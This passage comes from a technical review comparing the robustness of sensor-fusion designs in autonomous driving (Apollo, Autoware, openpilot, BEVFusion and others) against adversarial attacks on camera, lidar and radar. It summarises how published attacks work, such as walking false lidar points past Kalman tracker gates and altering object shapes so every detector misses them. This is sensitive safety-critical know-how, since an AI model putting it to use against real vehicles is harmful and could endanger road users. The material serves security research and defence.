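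Even these figures are somewhat noisy. Adding 10% false points raised RADIANT's mAP from 0.380 to 0.386 and CRN's from 0.575 to 0.582. False data shouldn't help a detector, so differences of less than about 0.01 probably mean little.

Removing 70% of the points is also a milder attack than it sounds. If a car returns ten points and each has an independent 70% chance of disappearing, the chance that all ten disappear is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. CRN also collects points from six earlier sweeps, which gives it more chances to keep one. An attacker who wanted to hide that car would remove all its points and leave the rest of the scene alone. In Kim and colleagues' tests, turning off three of the six radar views, which removes every return in those directions, lowered CRN's average precision for cars by 17%.

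The radar and camera results aren't strictly comparable, because the models' clean scores differ between the two sets of tests. RADIANT starts at 0.363 in the camera tests, which matches one version's published score on the nuScenes validation set. It starts at 0.380 in the radar tests, which matches the published test-set score of another version built on a different camera detector. CRN starts at 0.473 in the camera tests and at 0.575, its published test-set score, in the radar tests. The clean errors of RC-PDA and DORN also differ between the two sets. Strong blur still does several times more damage than false radar data, and in the detector tests it affected only one of six cameras.

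### Whether later fusion did better

The three depth estimators allow a rough comparison between late feature fusion (DORN) and fusion in the middle of the network (RC-PDA and Cam&mmWave). Each takes a single camera image, so here the blur covers the whole image input. Since their clean errors differ, a simple measure is the attacked error divided by the clean error:

ratio = (mean depth error under attack)/(mean depth error on clean data)

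A ratio of 2 means the attack doubled the error. Zhou and colleagues list RC-PDA twice in the camera tests, with clean errors of 0.831 and 1.279, and don't explain the difference, so the table includes both, at the strongest setting of each perturbation.

| Image perturbation | RC-PDA (clean error 0.831) | RC-PDA (clean error 1.279) | Cam&mmWave | DORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 2.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
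| Median blur | 2.9 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| Bilateral blur | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Vertical motion blur | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 2.3 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Radial motion blur | 3.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Rotational motion blur | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| LensAttack | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

With the first set of RC-PDA results, DORN was the least affected by six of the eight perturbations, including Gaussian blur, but the most affected by rotational blur. With the second set, it was the least affected by only three.

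The comparison also depends on whether one measures the error itself or the factor by which it grows. Under five of the eight strongest perturbations, RC-PDA's error in the first set was still lower than DORN's 2.384 on clean images. RC-PDA therefore gave better depth estimates throughout, even where its error grew by a larger factor. This assumes that Zhou and colleagues scored the models on the same pixels and distances. The original papers did not, since Lo and Vandewalle used sparse lidar points as the correct depths, whereas RC-PDA's developers merged several lidar scans into a denser map.

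The two mid-level models also differ greatly. Strong Gaussian blur multiplied Cam&mmWave's error by 5.2 and RC-PDA's by about 2, and DORN's increase was similar to RC-PDA's. The 251% increase in depth error that Zhou and colleagues report for even the weakest vertical blur applies only to Cam&mmWave. The increase was 104% for DORN and 48% or 37% for RC-PDA.

Lo and Vandewalle also trained an early-fusion version of DORN with the same settings. On clean data, its root-mean-square error was 5.345, compared with 5.194 for the late version and 5.382 for the camera-only model. They did not attack either version. Blurring the images given to both would test the effect of the fusion point much more directly than comparing three unrelated models, although the late version has an extra encoder.

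### Designs and attacks that remain untested

Zhou and colleagues could not include early fusion because the early-fusion models they found had no public code. They also did not test any system that combines the detections of independent camera and radar detectors, although driver-assistance systems often do this with rules. Their results therefore cannot show whether decision-level fusion would have resisted the same perturbations better.

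The perturbations are also a poor guide to the worst an attacker could do. Blur removes detail without steering the model towards a particular mistake. In the patch attacks on AVOD, calculated changes did far more harm than random ones, and the camera–radar models might rank differently under calculated changes.

An attacker who knew RADIANT's thresholds would give false radar returns a range error just small enough that the software does not discard them. RADIANT's weighting network also checks whether a return's speed agrees with the speed predicted for the object, but a carefully made false return could pass this check too. Such an attack could cause a depth error of at most T_d in RADIANT, whereas CRN has no comparable limit.

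Physical attacks on automotive radar exist. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of attacks on radio sensing, describes transmitted signals that made a vehicle's radar report nonexistent obstacles or miss real ones. It also describes a cheaper attack that falsifies distances using a copy of the radar chip and a microcontroller board. Khan and colleagues also list TileMask, which uses passive reflections to attack radar object detection, and MadRadar, which works without knowledge of the victim radar's settings. No published study appears to have used an optimised or physical radar attack to compare camera–radar fusion designs.

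### A proposed defence

Zhou and colleagues recommend that future systems estimate the reliability of both sensors, instead of filtering only the radar. One signal they suggest is the disagreement between the two depth estimates for the same point, scaled by their uncertainties:

e = |d_c − d_r|/(σ_c + σ_r + ε)

Here d_c and d_r are the camera and radar depths, σ_c and σ_r are their uncertainties, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the camera estimates 30 metres with an uncertainty of 3, and the radar measures 20 metres with an uncertainty of 1, then e is 2.5. The sensors disagree by 2.5 times their combined uncertainty, so at least one is probably wrong.

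The formula gives the same value whichever sensor the attacker altered, a problem shared by any rule with only two detectors. Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the current scene from earlier frames and the vehicle's own motion, then checking which sensor differs more from the prediction. For severe failures, they propose keeping separate camera-only and radar-dominant paths alongside the fused one and relying more on whichever still seems reliable. That would give a deep-fusion system some of the independence of decision-level fusion, but they have not built or tested it.

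## Decision-level fusion in complete driving software

Neither the controlled camera–lidar experiments nor the 75 million simulated lidar attacks included independent detectors. Most of the remaining evidence on whether such detectors resist attack better comes from complete driving software (Apollo, Autoware and openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system). In tests on these systems and their detectors, attackers sometimes had to defeat every sensor to hide an obstacle, but sometimes needed to defeat only one to hide a car or make the vehicle brake. The outcome depends on how the software combines the detectors' outputs and how it tracks objects from frame to frame.

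### How Apollo turns detections into tracks

Apollo runs a separate detector for each sensor. Its lidar branch groups points into cells and summarises each cell by features such as the number of points, their height and their reflection strength. A neural network then detects obstacles from these cells.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the next step in both Apollo and Autoware as hard-coded matching and prioritisation rules. Matching is the association step, and prioritisation determines which result the software keeps when the two detectors differ.

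Tracking then links the objects across frames. Hallyburton and colleagues note that Apollo, Autoware and openpilot all use versions of the Kalman filter. It predicts where an object should be from its earlier position and motion, then shifts the prediction towards the new measurement. A tracker can also have a gate that rejects implausible measurements. If z is the difference between the measured and predicted positions, and the matrix Q describes how large such differences normally are, the gate computes

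g = zᵀQ⁻¹z

and rejects the measurement if g is above a threshold. For a single distance with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, a gate that passes 99% of genuine measurements accepts anything within 1.3 metres of the prediction.

*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Apollo and Autoware treat an object as valid only after detecting it several times within a short window. Trackers can keep an established object through a few missed frames by predicting its position.

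Suppose a system requires detections in three of five frames, and errors in different frames are independent. A false alarm that occurs in 2% of frames then passes less than 0.01% of the time, while a real car detected in 97% of frames almost always passes. The requirement protects very well against random errors, but an attacker can repeat the same error in every frame.

If the lidar detects a car and the camera doesn't, the combining rule determines what happens to the track. Under an "either" rule, repeated lidar detections build up the track even though the camera never detects the car. Under a "both" rule, the track never forms, or fades if it already exists, however often the lidar detects the car.

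### False lidar points that repeat

Hallyburton and colleagues tested whether repeated false points could get past a tracker. They built their own Kalman tracker with a 99% gate and gave it detections from Frustum PointNet five times a second. This test therefore concerns cascaded fusion, not Apollo. They limited the attacker to 65 false points per frame, about a third of the number they assumed possible.

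In one scene, a car was stopped across an intersection, 35 metres from the victim. Over two seconds, the attacker placed ten clusters of false points behind it, spaced so that the car seemed to accelerate towards the victim. Eight of the ten produced detections that passed the gate, and the tracker then predicted a collision in just over a second. A false object detected in 80% of frames would also pass the three-of-five requirement 94% of the time.

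The other scene is a motorway, where the tracker already has a reliable track of the car ahead. A large jump would fail the gate, so the attacker moved the false position away gradually. Each accepted measurement changes the estimated speed, which shifts both the next predicted position and the range of positions the gate accepts in the direction the attacker wants. After five false clusters in one second, the car ahead appeared to be accelerating away, although the gap hadn't changed. Hallyburton and colleagues expect adaptive cruise control to respond by speeding up, but they inferred this from the track and did not simulate it.

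A separate case study used Apollo's own detectors and fusion. Because Hallyburton and colleagues had no clear way to alter the lidar data while the simulator was running, they recorded a normal drive, added false points to the recording, ran Apollo on it and replayed the resulting control commands in the simulator. Apollo initially followed the car ahead. When false points appeared in front of that car, Apollo reported a new obstacle nearby, braked hard and stopped in its lane. The camera detector detected the real car throughout.

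Attacking one sensor was therefore enough to stop a vehicle that ran independent detectors, at least in this scene. The case study includes no success rate. It is also stronger evidence that Apollo decided to brake than of how the vehicle behaved afterward, because the recorded sensor data no longer matched the vehicle's position once it slowed down.

Apollo may have accepted an obstacle that only the lidar reported, as an "either" rule would, or its association step may have paired the false obstacle with the camera's detection of the real car, since both lay in the same direction. Repeating the test with false points on an empty road would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, the camera detector gave no protection against the false obstacle.

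Hallyburton and colleagues had also planned to place false points behind the car ahead, where their single-frame attacks worked better. They found that Apollo's ability to take evasive action was too limited for this to be a useful test. It barely reacted even when they drove a car straight at it and supplied correct perception data. The Apollo result therefore covers a created obstacle, but not a hidden or displaced car.

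### One object that two detectors miss

To hide an obstacle from a system with an "either" rule, an attacker has to defeat both detectors. Cao and colleagues did this with one object by slightly altering its shape, which affects both the image and the lidar returns. Their attack was white-box with respect to the detectors but ignored the combining rule. An optimiser lowered the sum

c_camera + c_lidar

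where c_camera and c_lidar are the two detectors' confidence scores for the object. If neither detector reports the object, no rule that works only on their lists can recover it.

They tested two Apollo lidar detectors, from versions 5.5 and 2.5, each paired with either Apollo's camera detector or YOLOv3, which Autoware includes. For each kind of object, they used 100 KITTI frames in which the detectors always found an unaltered version. The object stood 7 metres ahead. The table shows how often both detectors missed the altered version.

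| Object and camera detector | With newer lidar detector | With older lidar detector |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone, Apollo camera | 100% | 100% |
| Bench, YOLOv3 | 100% | 100% |
| Toy car, Apollo camera | 91% | 96% |
| Toy car, YOLOv3 | 93% | 97% |

The newer lidar detector has 65% more trainable parameters, but it reduced the success rate for the toy car by only 4 or 5 percentage points. Random changes to the cone's shape, about as large as the optimised ones, succeeded 8% of the time. The attack's success therefore depends on optimising the changes and not merely on the cone looking worn.

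Cao and colleagues then tested the cone on Apollo 5.0 in a simulator, with the vehicle travelling at 30 km/h. The vehicle hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100 comparison runs. The logs show that both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame. Because the detectors never disagreed, the 100% collision rate does not measure how well Apollo's combining rule handles disagreement.

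The physical evidence is more limited. Cao and colleagues could test only lidar on a real vehicle. An older Apollo detector found a 75-centimetre altered cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 frames for an ordinary box. They tested both sensors together on a small model road, using a printed cone at less than a sixth of full size. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while at least one found the ordinary cone at 19.

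None of these joint tests shows whether defeating one detector would have been enough, because Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object. They reason that, as long as one sensor is intact, some fusion algorithm could always use it to correct the result. That is true, but the algorithm would also have to identify which sensor is intact.

The results suggest that a second detector adds little protection when the attacker can change the object's shape freely enough. The attack always succeeded when each coordinate of the cone's surface could shift by up to 2 centimetres. It succeeded in 93% of frames when the limit was 1 centimetre, and in 76% when it was half a centimetre. Measuring how much harder the second detector makes the attack would require comparing the smallest change that defeats each detector alone with the smallest that defeats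 both.

Keeping the exact detectors secret offers limited protection too. Toy cars designed for one pair of detectors succeeded against other pairs about 75% of the time on average. Smoothing the sensor data reduced the cone attack's success rate from 100% to 66% without affecting normal detection, but Cao and colleagues note that an adaptive attack can bypass such defences.

### Adding radar

Zhu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that an intact detector can defeat an attack. They combined PointPillars for lidar, YOLOv3 for the camera and a conventional radar detector. A car counted as detected if any of the three found it, which extends the "either" rule to three sensors. Their tests on 100 KITTI scenes used simulated radar signals, because KITTI has no radar data.

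The table shows the share of target cars that each detector found under three attacks. The first is an earlier attack that uses an object on the car's roof to target camera and lidar. The other two use small boards that also affect radar. One chooses the boards' placement and appearance with a general-purpose search, and the other uses Zhu and colleagues' full method.

| Attack | Lidar | Camera | Radar | Any detector |
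|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof object | 51% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Boards, general search | 33% | 21% | 35% | 66% |
| Boards, full method | 2% | 3% | 1% | 6% |

The roof object nearly eliminated camera detection and halved lidar detection, but it never hid a car from the combined system. The rule requires only one detector to find the car, and the radar always did. The experiment doesn't show that a vehicle would act on the radar detection alone. Radar data include clutter, so software that braked for every unconfirmed return would often stop for nothing.

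The general search shows what three partly working detectors can achieve together. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one finds the car is

1 − (1 − 0.33)(1 − 0.21)(1 − 0.35) = 0.66

which matches the measured result. None of the detectors was reliable by itself under this attack, but together they found about two-thirds of the cars. The full method removed nearly all of this protection by attacking each detector more effectively.

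Zhu and colleagues also drove a test vehicle towards a parked car, from 30 metres away to 5 metres away, in two locations. Without the attack, each detector found the car in at least 97% of 343 frames. With two boards in place, at least one detector found it in only 10% of 351 frames. All three missed it in every frame beyond 15 metres, and the combined detection rate between 10 and 5 metres was 24%.

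Tracking can discard most of the correct detections that survive the attack, because the requirement that suppresses random false alarms also suppresses these detections. A car detected in 24% of frames would meet the hypothetical three-of-five requirement only 9% of the time.

To study the effect on driving, Zhu and colleagues fed their perception results into Apollo and observed its planning module. The vehicle stopped 8 metres before the parked car when there was no attack, but hit it in both scenes under attack. This tests Apollo's response to missing objects, but not its fusion, because the perception results came from Zhu and colleagues' own detectors.

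### Decision-level and deep fusion under the same kind of attack

Zhu and colleagues also adapted the attack to six other fusion systems and ran it on the same KITTI scenes. Detection fell from 100% to 8% for BEVFusion and to 10% for HD-FPNet, a cascade that uses all three sensors. It fell to between 0% and 4% for the other four systems, which each combine radar with one other sensor. Decision-level fusion, with detection at 6%, had no visible advantage once the attack covered all its sensors.

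They then changed one property of the boards at a time to estimate how much each system depends on each sensor. Colour mainly affects camera detections, orientation mainly affects radar, and they changed position to affect lidar. For each property, they recorded the largest change in the final detection score. The table gives selected results as shares of the total effect.

| System | Fusion | Lidar | Camera | Radar |
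|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBFusion | Decision-level | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| BEVFusion | Feature-level | 0.81 | 0.19 | Not used |
| HD-FPNet | Cascaded | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| RRPN | Cascaded | Not used | 0.01 | 0.99 |

WBFusion, which merges finished bounding boxes, has the most even shares. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it is more robust than the other designs because attacking only some of its sensors may not change the result.

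The shares support only part of this conclusion. Suppose attacking any one of three sensors lowers one system's score by 0.1 and another system's score by 0.9. The three sensors would have equal shares in both systems, although the second system is far easier to attack. An even split therefore means that no single sensor dominates, but an attack on one sensor could still succeed.

The method also doesn't fully isolate lidar. In Zhu and colleagues' measurements, moving the boards strongly affected all three detectors, so part of the share assigned to lidar may come through the camera or radar. A better comparison would alter one sensor's data, leave the others untouched and report the success rate for each system.

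### A rule that trusts the wrong sensor

Even without an attacker, a combining rule can discard the correct measurement. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, studied this problem in openpilot 0.8.5, which combines finished camera and radar estimates of the vehicle ahead. The default rule works as follows:

1. At very low speed, if a vehicle is close ahead, use the closest radar detection.
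2. Otherwise, if the camera detector's confidence is 50% or lower, report no vehicle.
3. If the camera detector is confident and a radar detection matches, use the radar's measurements.
4. If no radar detection matches, use the camera's estimate.

In normal driving, the camera detector alone decides whether a vehicle exists, and the radar can only refine the measurements. Blinding the camera therefore hides a real vehicle even if the radar detects it clearly, and deceiving the camera creates a false one without support from the radar. The software would resist the false vehicle if it required detections from both sensors, and would keep the real one if it accepted a detection from either. False radar data cannot create or delete a vehicle, except at low speed, where the radar takes priority.

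In one simulated drive, a cyclist cut in from the right, 2.9 metres ahead. The radar estimate was 3.9 metres, close to the true distance. The camera estimate was 11.8 metres with a confidence of only 13.5%, so the rule returned no obstacle ahead. The car kept accelerating and hit the cyclist.

Zhong and colleagues searched for more such cases by simulating traffic on a straight local road and a curved highway. Their program repeatedly changed the behaviour of six other vehicles and favoured scenes in which the fused estimate was wrong while one sensor's estimate was right. An estimate counted as wrong if it was off by more than 4 metres in distance ahead, 1 metre sideways or 2.5 metres per second in speed.

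When a collision occurred, they replayed the scene with a different rule that always chose the sensor estimate closest to the truth. If the replay avoided the collision, they attributed the collision to the original rule. They also synchronised the simulator with openpilot, because random communication delays could otherwise have changed a replay's outcome.

The search found more than 150 such collisions across two fusion rules, openpilot's default and one based on a Kalman filter from MathWorks. The second rule uses the lane predicted from the camera image to discard stationary radar detections outside the car's lane, then combines the remaining detections over time. An error in the predicted lane could therefore make the rule discard a correct radar detection.

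The 150 collisions don't give a failure rate, because the program searched for bad cases. They also involved ordinary traffic, not adversarial attacks. But they reveal a weakness that an attacker could exploit by causing errors in the preferred sensor, without interfering with the other one.

The rule used for the replays relies on whichever sensor is still correct, like the algorithm that Cao and colleagues' argument requires. The rule worked in these cases only because the simulator supplied the true position of every vehicle.

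### What separate outputs offer

Independent detectors make such failures easier to find. Zhong and colleagues could record the camera and radar estimates, identify when the rule chose the worse one and replay the drive with another rule. BEVFusion has no separate camera and lidar detections to compare, so engineers would have to examine learned features or rerun the network with altered inputs. Cao and colleagues list easier debugging, interchangeable detectors and the option to add explicit safety rules among the practical advantages of rule-based fusion.

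These advantages help most if the software uses the disagreement instead of discarding it. When the radar estimate put the cyclist at 3.9 metres and the camera detector assigned low confidence to anything ahead, the software could have slowed down without deciding which was right. Slowing down in such cases might prevent many collisions caused by an attack on one sensor. It would also let an attacker slow traffic with false detections, though gentle braking is usually less dangerous than an emergency stop.

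If the fusion rule accepts an object that any one detector reports, adding a detector makes objects harder to hide, as the radar did in Zhu and colleagues' roof-object test. It makes them easier to hide if the rule requires all detectors to agree, as Autoware's does.

Comparing outputs doesn't help when an attack makes every detector miss the object, as in Cao and colleagues' simulator runs. Detectors with different weaknesses would make such an attack harder, and Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar or placing more cameras and lidars at different positions. They caution that radar would not fully solve the problem, because an object's shape can also affect its radar returns. Zhu and colleagues' boards later defeated cameras, lidar and radar.

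The openpilot and Apollo versions in these tests date from 2021 or earlier, and later releases may use different detectors or a different fusion rule. Replacing only the fusion rule could change which single-sensor attacks succeed, but it would not recover an object that every detector misses.

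## Why the comparisons disagree

Two studies can rank fusion designs differently because of the fusion itself, or because they used different detectors, attacks or scores. The table lists the main experiments that attacked more than one way of combining driving sensors. "Tuned" means that the experimenters computed the attack separately for each model. The last row covers *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025), which delayed the camera data, the lidar data or both without changing their content.

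| Study | Designs tested | Sensor attacked | Attacker's knowledge | Tuned to each model? | Dataset | Measure | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Early, late feature fusion | Camera or lidar | White-box, plus some transferred attacks | Yes | Waymo, KITTI | mAP for 2D boxes | Model size |
| Yang and colleagues | Late feature fusion, averaged outputs | Camera, lidar or stereo depth | White-box | Yes | KITTI | Average precision for 2D boxes | Final layers and their training |
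| Hallyburton and colleagues | Cascaded, feature-level | Lidar | Black-box | No, same settings for all | KITTI | Share of cars attackable, points needed | Detectors, lidar format, clean accuracy |
| Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues | Cascaded, feature-level, decision-level | Lidar | No model knowledge needed | No | KITTI | Share of targets detected | Detectors, rule for a correct detection |
| Cheng and colleagues | Point decoration, feature-level, BEV | Camera | White-box | Yes | nuScenes | mAP, target's score | Image network, detection head |
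| Cui and colleagues | Feature-level, BEV | Camera, lidar or both | White-box | Yes | nuScenes | Target's score, share hidden | Image network, detection head |
| Abdelfattah and colleagues | Cascaded, feature-level | Camera and lidar | White-box | Yes | KITTI | Share of cars lost | Object size, optimisation steps |
| Zhou and colleagues | Feature-level, BEV, late feature fusion | Camera or radar | Black-box | No | nuScenes | mAP or depth error | Almost everything, including the task |
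| Zhu, Miao and colleagues | Cascaded, feature-level, decision-level | All sensors in use | At least the system's outputs | Yes | KITTI with simulated radar | Share of cars detected | Detectors, number of sensors |
| Shahriar and colleagues | Feature-level, BEV | Camera, lidar or both | Access to the vehicle's network | No | KITTI, nuScenes | mAP, tracking accuracy | Task, dataset, detectors |

### Studies that share a design or a detector

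The studies in the first two rows come closest to changing only the fusion method, but their results can't be combined into one ranking. Wang and colleagues compared early fusion with late feature fusion, and Yang and colleagues compared late feature fusion with averaging. Because both studies tested late feature fusion, it could in principle link all three designs. But Yang and colleagues' attacks on KITTI broke both of their models so thoroughly that there was almost no difference between them to measure.

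Elsewhere, the most useful studies to compare are those that attacked the same detectors. Hallyburton and colleagues added points to the lidar data of Frustum ConvNet and AVOD, and Cao and colleagues removed points from it. In the first study, the two detectors were in the same group for the number of false points needed. In the second, they kept almost equal shares of their car detections behind a 6-degree gap in the lidar data. Frustum ConvNet uses cascaded fusion and AVOD uses feature-level fusion, so the type of fusion seems to have made little difference for these two detectors.

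Cheng et al. and Cui et al. both attacked DeepInteraction and BEVFusion through the camera. Both found that DeepInteraction loses more of an object's score than BEVFusion does when the altered surface is on that object. The results of Zhou et al. can't be compared in this way, because none of the other studies used blur or tested a camera–radar model with one sensor altered.

Decision-level fusion appears in only two rows. In one, the attacker removed lidar points without adapting to the system, and in the other, the attacker targeted every sensor. Neither study tested a single-sensor attack tuned to a decision-level system and its combining rule. Yang and colleagues' averaging model comes closest to such a test, but a practical system would probably not use a plain average of unbounded scores.

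### Labels and detectors

Studies can appear to contradict each other because they use "late" for different designs. Wang and colleagues found early fusion more robust than late fusion under one kind of attack, whereas Zhu and colleagues concluded that a late design was the most robust of those they tested. Wang's late model has a shared output layer and Zhu's merges finished bounding boxes, so both findings could be true.

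The term "early" causes similar confusion. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) uses it for point decoration methods, which attach image features to lidar points. Shahriar and colleagues call MVXNet, one of their detectors, early fusion, although it combines the lidar data with features that a network has already extracted from the image.

Even with consistent labels, published detectors differ in ways that can affect their vulnerability more than the type of fusion does. In Sato and colleagues' tests, an attack on PointPillars succeeded between 10% and 100% of the time, depending on the training data. A 20-percentage-point gap in attack success between two fusion detectors trained on different data could therefore have nothing to do with fusion.

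### Limits in different units

The studies limit their attackers in intensity steps, metres, numbers of points, degrees, patch area or frames of delay, and which sensor seems weaker can depend on where those limits are set. Suppose a detector's score for a car falls by 0.4 for each intensity step the attacker may change in the image, and by 2 for each metre the attacker may shift the lidar points. With limits of 2 steps and 0.3 metres, the camera attack lowers the score by 0.8 and the lidar attack by 0.6, so the camera seems weaker. With a lidar limit of 0.5 metres, the lidar attack lowers the score by 1.0 and the lidar seems weaker, although the detector hasn't changed.

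This affects any claim about which sensor is easier to attack, but not Wang and colleagues' comparison of early with late feature fusion, because both models were attacked on the same sensor under the same limit.

The comparisons are also harder to interpret because the attacker's knowledge of the model often varies with the sensor. Khan and colleagues find that black-box attacks mostly target cameras, while attacks on lidar and radar usually assume white-box access. But among the fusion studies in the table, the two that attacked only the lidar needed no knowledge of the model, while the one that attacked only the camera had full access to it. The greater damage done through the camera may therefore be partly due to the attacker's greater access to the model.

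### Fixed and tuned attacks

Testing a design with an attack that wasn't adapted to it can make the design look much safer than it is. For example, false lidar points on an empty road rarely fooled the cascaded detectors, but false points behind a real car did.

Yang and colleagues' tests of three defences for a network that recognises kitchen actions from video frames, motion and sound show how large the effect can be. They computed one attack on the video using a video-only model, without knowledge of the fusion network. The other attack used full access to the defended network to change the video features just before fusion. The table gives the share of clips in which the network still named the right verb.

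| Defence | Attack transferred from a video-only model | White-box attack on the video features |
|---|---|---|
| LEL with robust training | 54.5% | 9.4% |
| Gating with robust training | 56.9% | 18.8% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 58.0% | 53.6% |

Under the transferred attack, the three are nearly equal, and an engineer might choose whichever needed the least compute. They differ clearly under the white-box attack. Some of the difference between the two attacks' results may come from attacking features instead of the input, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge. But Yang and colleagues say the scores in the first column are good because transferred attacks are not adaptive.

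Wang and colleagues report a similar reversal in their appendix. Training early fusion on whole-image attacks made it less robust to most white-box attacks of that kind, but clearly more robust to attacks transferred from an image-only model that had undergone the same training. Researchers who tested only transferred attacks would have recommended a defence that failed against a better-informed attacker.

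Tuning has its own drawback, because each model then faces a different attack. Abdelfattah and colleagues tuned their roof object to each detector, but one object could be more than twice the volume of the other. Even with equal limits, an optimiser may find a good attack on one network and fail to find one on another, which would make the second look more robust. Cui and colleagues found that DeepInteraction and BEVFusion swapped places in the robustness ranking when they switched optimisation methods.

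Researchers could reduce both problems by running several fixed and tuned attacks on every design under the same limits and scoring each design by its worst result. The score would still depend on which attacks they tried.

### Hiding, creating and the choice of score

A design that resists one kind of error can be prone to the opposite one. EPNet was much easier to fool than Frustum PointNet with false lidar points on an empty road. But when Abdelfattah and colleagues tried to hide cars by changing only the shape of a roof object, EPNet lost far fewer cars than Frustum PointNet. A study of phantom objects and a study of hidden ones could therefore rank these two detectors in opposite orders and both be correct.

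The ranking can also depend on whether losses are measured in absolute or relative terms. With a 6-degree gap in the lidar data, Autoware lost 29 of the 44 cars it had been detecting, and AVOD lost 39 of 82. Autoware lost fewer cars but a larger share of its detections, 66% compared with 48%.

Neither figure is sufficient by itself. A detector that found almost nothing before the attack would have a tiny absolute loss, but could still be less useful afterwards than one that found everything and then lost a lot. For judging danger on the road, the number of objects still detected matters most, provided that the systems use the same rule for a correct detection. AVOD still detected nearly three times as many cars as Autoware after the attack, but the two systems used different rules.

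### Delayed data and the choice of task

Shahriar and colleagues avoided one of these obstacles by testing delays, which are measured in the same unit for both sensors. They replaced current camera or lidar data with data from up to five frames earlier and labelled it as new. They tested detection with MVXNet on KITTI and BEVFusion on nuScenes, and tracking with MMF-JDT on KITTI.

Detection depended mainly on the lidar. Delaying the lidar by one frame lowered MVXNet's average precision for cars from 84.1 to 9.7 out of 100, while camera delays had almost no effect. BEVFusion's score for cars fell from 88.8 to 30.5 when the lidar was one frame late, to about 82 when the camera was, and to 9.6 when both were.

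Tracking depended more on the camera. A camera delay of three frames reduced MMF-JDT's tracking accuracy for cars by 73%. This score falls when the tracker misses cars, reports false ones or confuses their identities. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that tracking needs less precise 3D boxes than detection does, and that the texture in a camera image distinguishes cars better than sparse lidar points do.

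The scoring probably explains some of this contrast. KITTI's lidar makes about ten scans a second, so a car moving at 10 metres per second relative to the sensor travels about one metre between scans. If the detected position of a 4-metre car is off by one metre, the detection fails the 0.7 overlap threshold often used on KITTI. Old lidar data can therefore sharply lower the detection score even when the detector recognises every car.

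The tracking score seems less sensitive to delay. Delaying both sensors by the same five frames, about half a second, lowered it by only 1.4%, although many cars would have moved several metres in that time. Random delays of up to five frames in both sensors lowered it by 60.5%, because they also disturbed the order of the frames. The tracker differs from the two detectors in model as well as task. Adding a tracker to MVXNet and repeating the delays would better test whether the task itself changes which sensor is weaker.

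The length of a one-frame delay also differs between the datasets. If the delay on nuScenes is counted in labelled frames, which come twice a second, it lasts five times as long as on KITTI. Comparing the scores for MVXNet and BEVFusion therefore can't establish which detector handles old data better.

The difference in task may also explain why AVOD relied mostly on lidar in Park and colleagues' tests, while Wang and colleagues' YOLOv4 detectors did not. AVOD draws boxes in 3D, where distance is essential, and the YOLOv4 models draw them on the image. Wang and colleagues chose 2D boxes so that they could compare fusion directly with a camera-only detector, and the camera-only model scored higher than the lidar-only one on that task.

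The sensor whose delay affects a model less can still be the easier one to attack. BEVFusion lost little accuracy when its camera images were delayed, but an adversarial patch on the road, seen by the same camera, severely reduced its accuracy.

Datasets also differ in how much an intact sensor can help. In Yang and colleagues' KITTI tests, models using a single input scored between 87.0 and 92.9 for cars at medium difficulty, while a model using all three scored 93.5. In the kitchen videos, single inputs identified the verb in 40% to 53% of clips, compared with 59% for all three. Each KITTI input contains nearly all the information needed, so averaging or voting can draw more useful information from the intact inputs there than in the kitchen videos.

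In bad weather, too, the choice between early and late fusion seems to depend on the sensors, the form of their data and the expected failure rates, according to *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023). Late fusion appears to do better when the weather affects the sensors unequally and at least one still works fully. A single-sensor attack also meets that condition, but an attacker, unlike the weather, can search for the input that a particular fusion network handles worst.

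### What the 2026 review counts

Khan and colleagues' April 2026 review is the broadest recent survey of these attacks, but it doesn't rank early and late fusion. It covers 48 papers published between 2019 and 2025, selected from 124 candidates. Of these, 41 cover attacks that manipulate sensor input, 7 cover attacks that interfere with later processing, and 6 cover attacks on fusion. Some papers fall into more than one category.

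The review separately counts seven papers that attack multi-sensor systems. Two of them concern localisation, which is working out the vehicle's own position, leaving five about detecting other objects. These figures cover only the 48 papers chosen for the review. The seven don't include Wang and colleagues' comparison of early and late feature fusion or Abdelfattah and colleagues' comparison of cascaded and feature-level fusion.

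Khan and colleagues classify attacks by where they interfere with the software. They conclude that attacks on early and late fusion exploit different weaknesses, and that current fusion algorithms can't handle either kind, but they don't measure which design fails more often.

Khan and colleagues' own demonstration doesn't provide one either. They inserted a picture of a pedestrian into a KITTI image and a matching cluster of points into the lidar scan. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave to a real car. They describe the target design as early fusion, but it is again feature-level fusion in the terms used here. Because the false pedestrian appeared in both sensors' data, two independent detectors might well have detected it too.

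The review notes that papers demonstrating an attack on one sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without testing whether a particular fusion method stops the attack, which helps explain why so few comparisons exist. Khan and colleagues attribute the lack of testing partly to a widespread assumption that redundancy makes fusion secure, and partly to the resources needed to coordinate attacks on several sensors.

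### How closely the tested models resemble current vehicles

None of the studies in the table tested a car maker's own fusion software. Khan and colleagues note that academic researchers have little access to the fusion logic of commercial vehicles. They found real-world testing of any kind in only 15 of the 48 papers.

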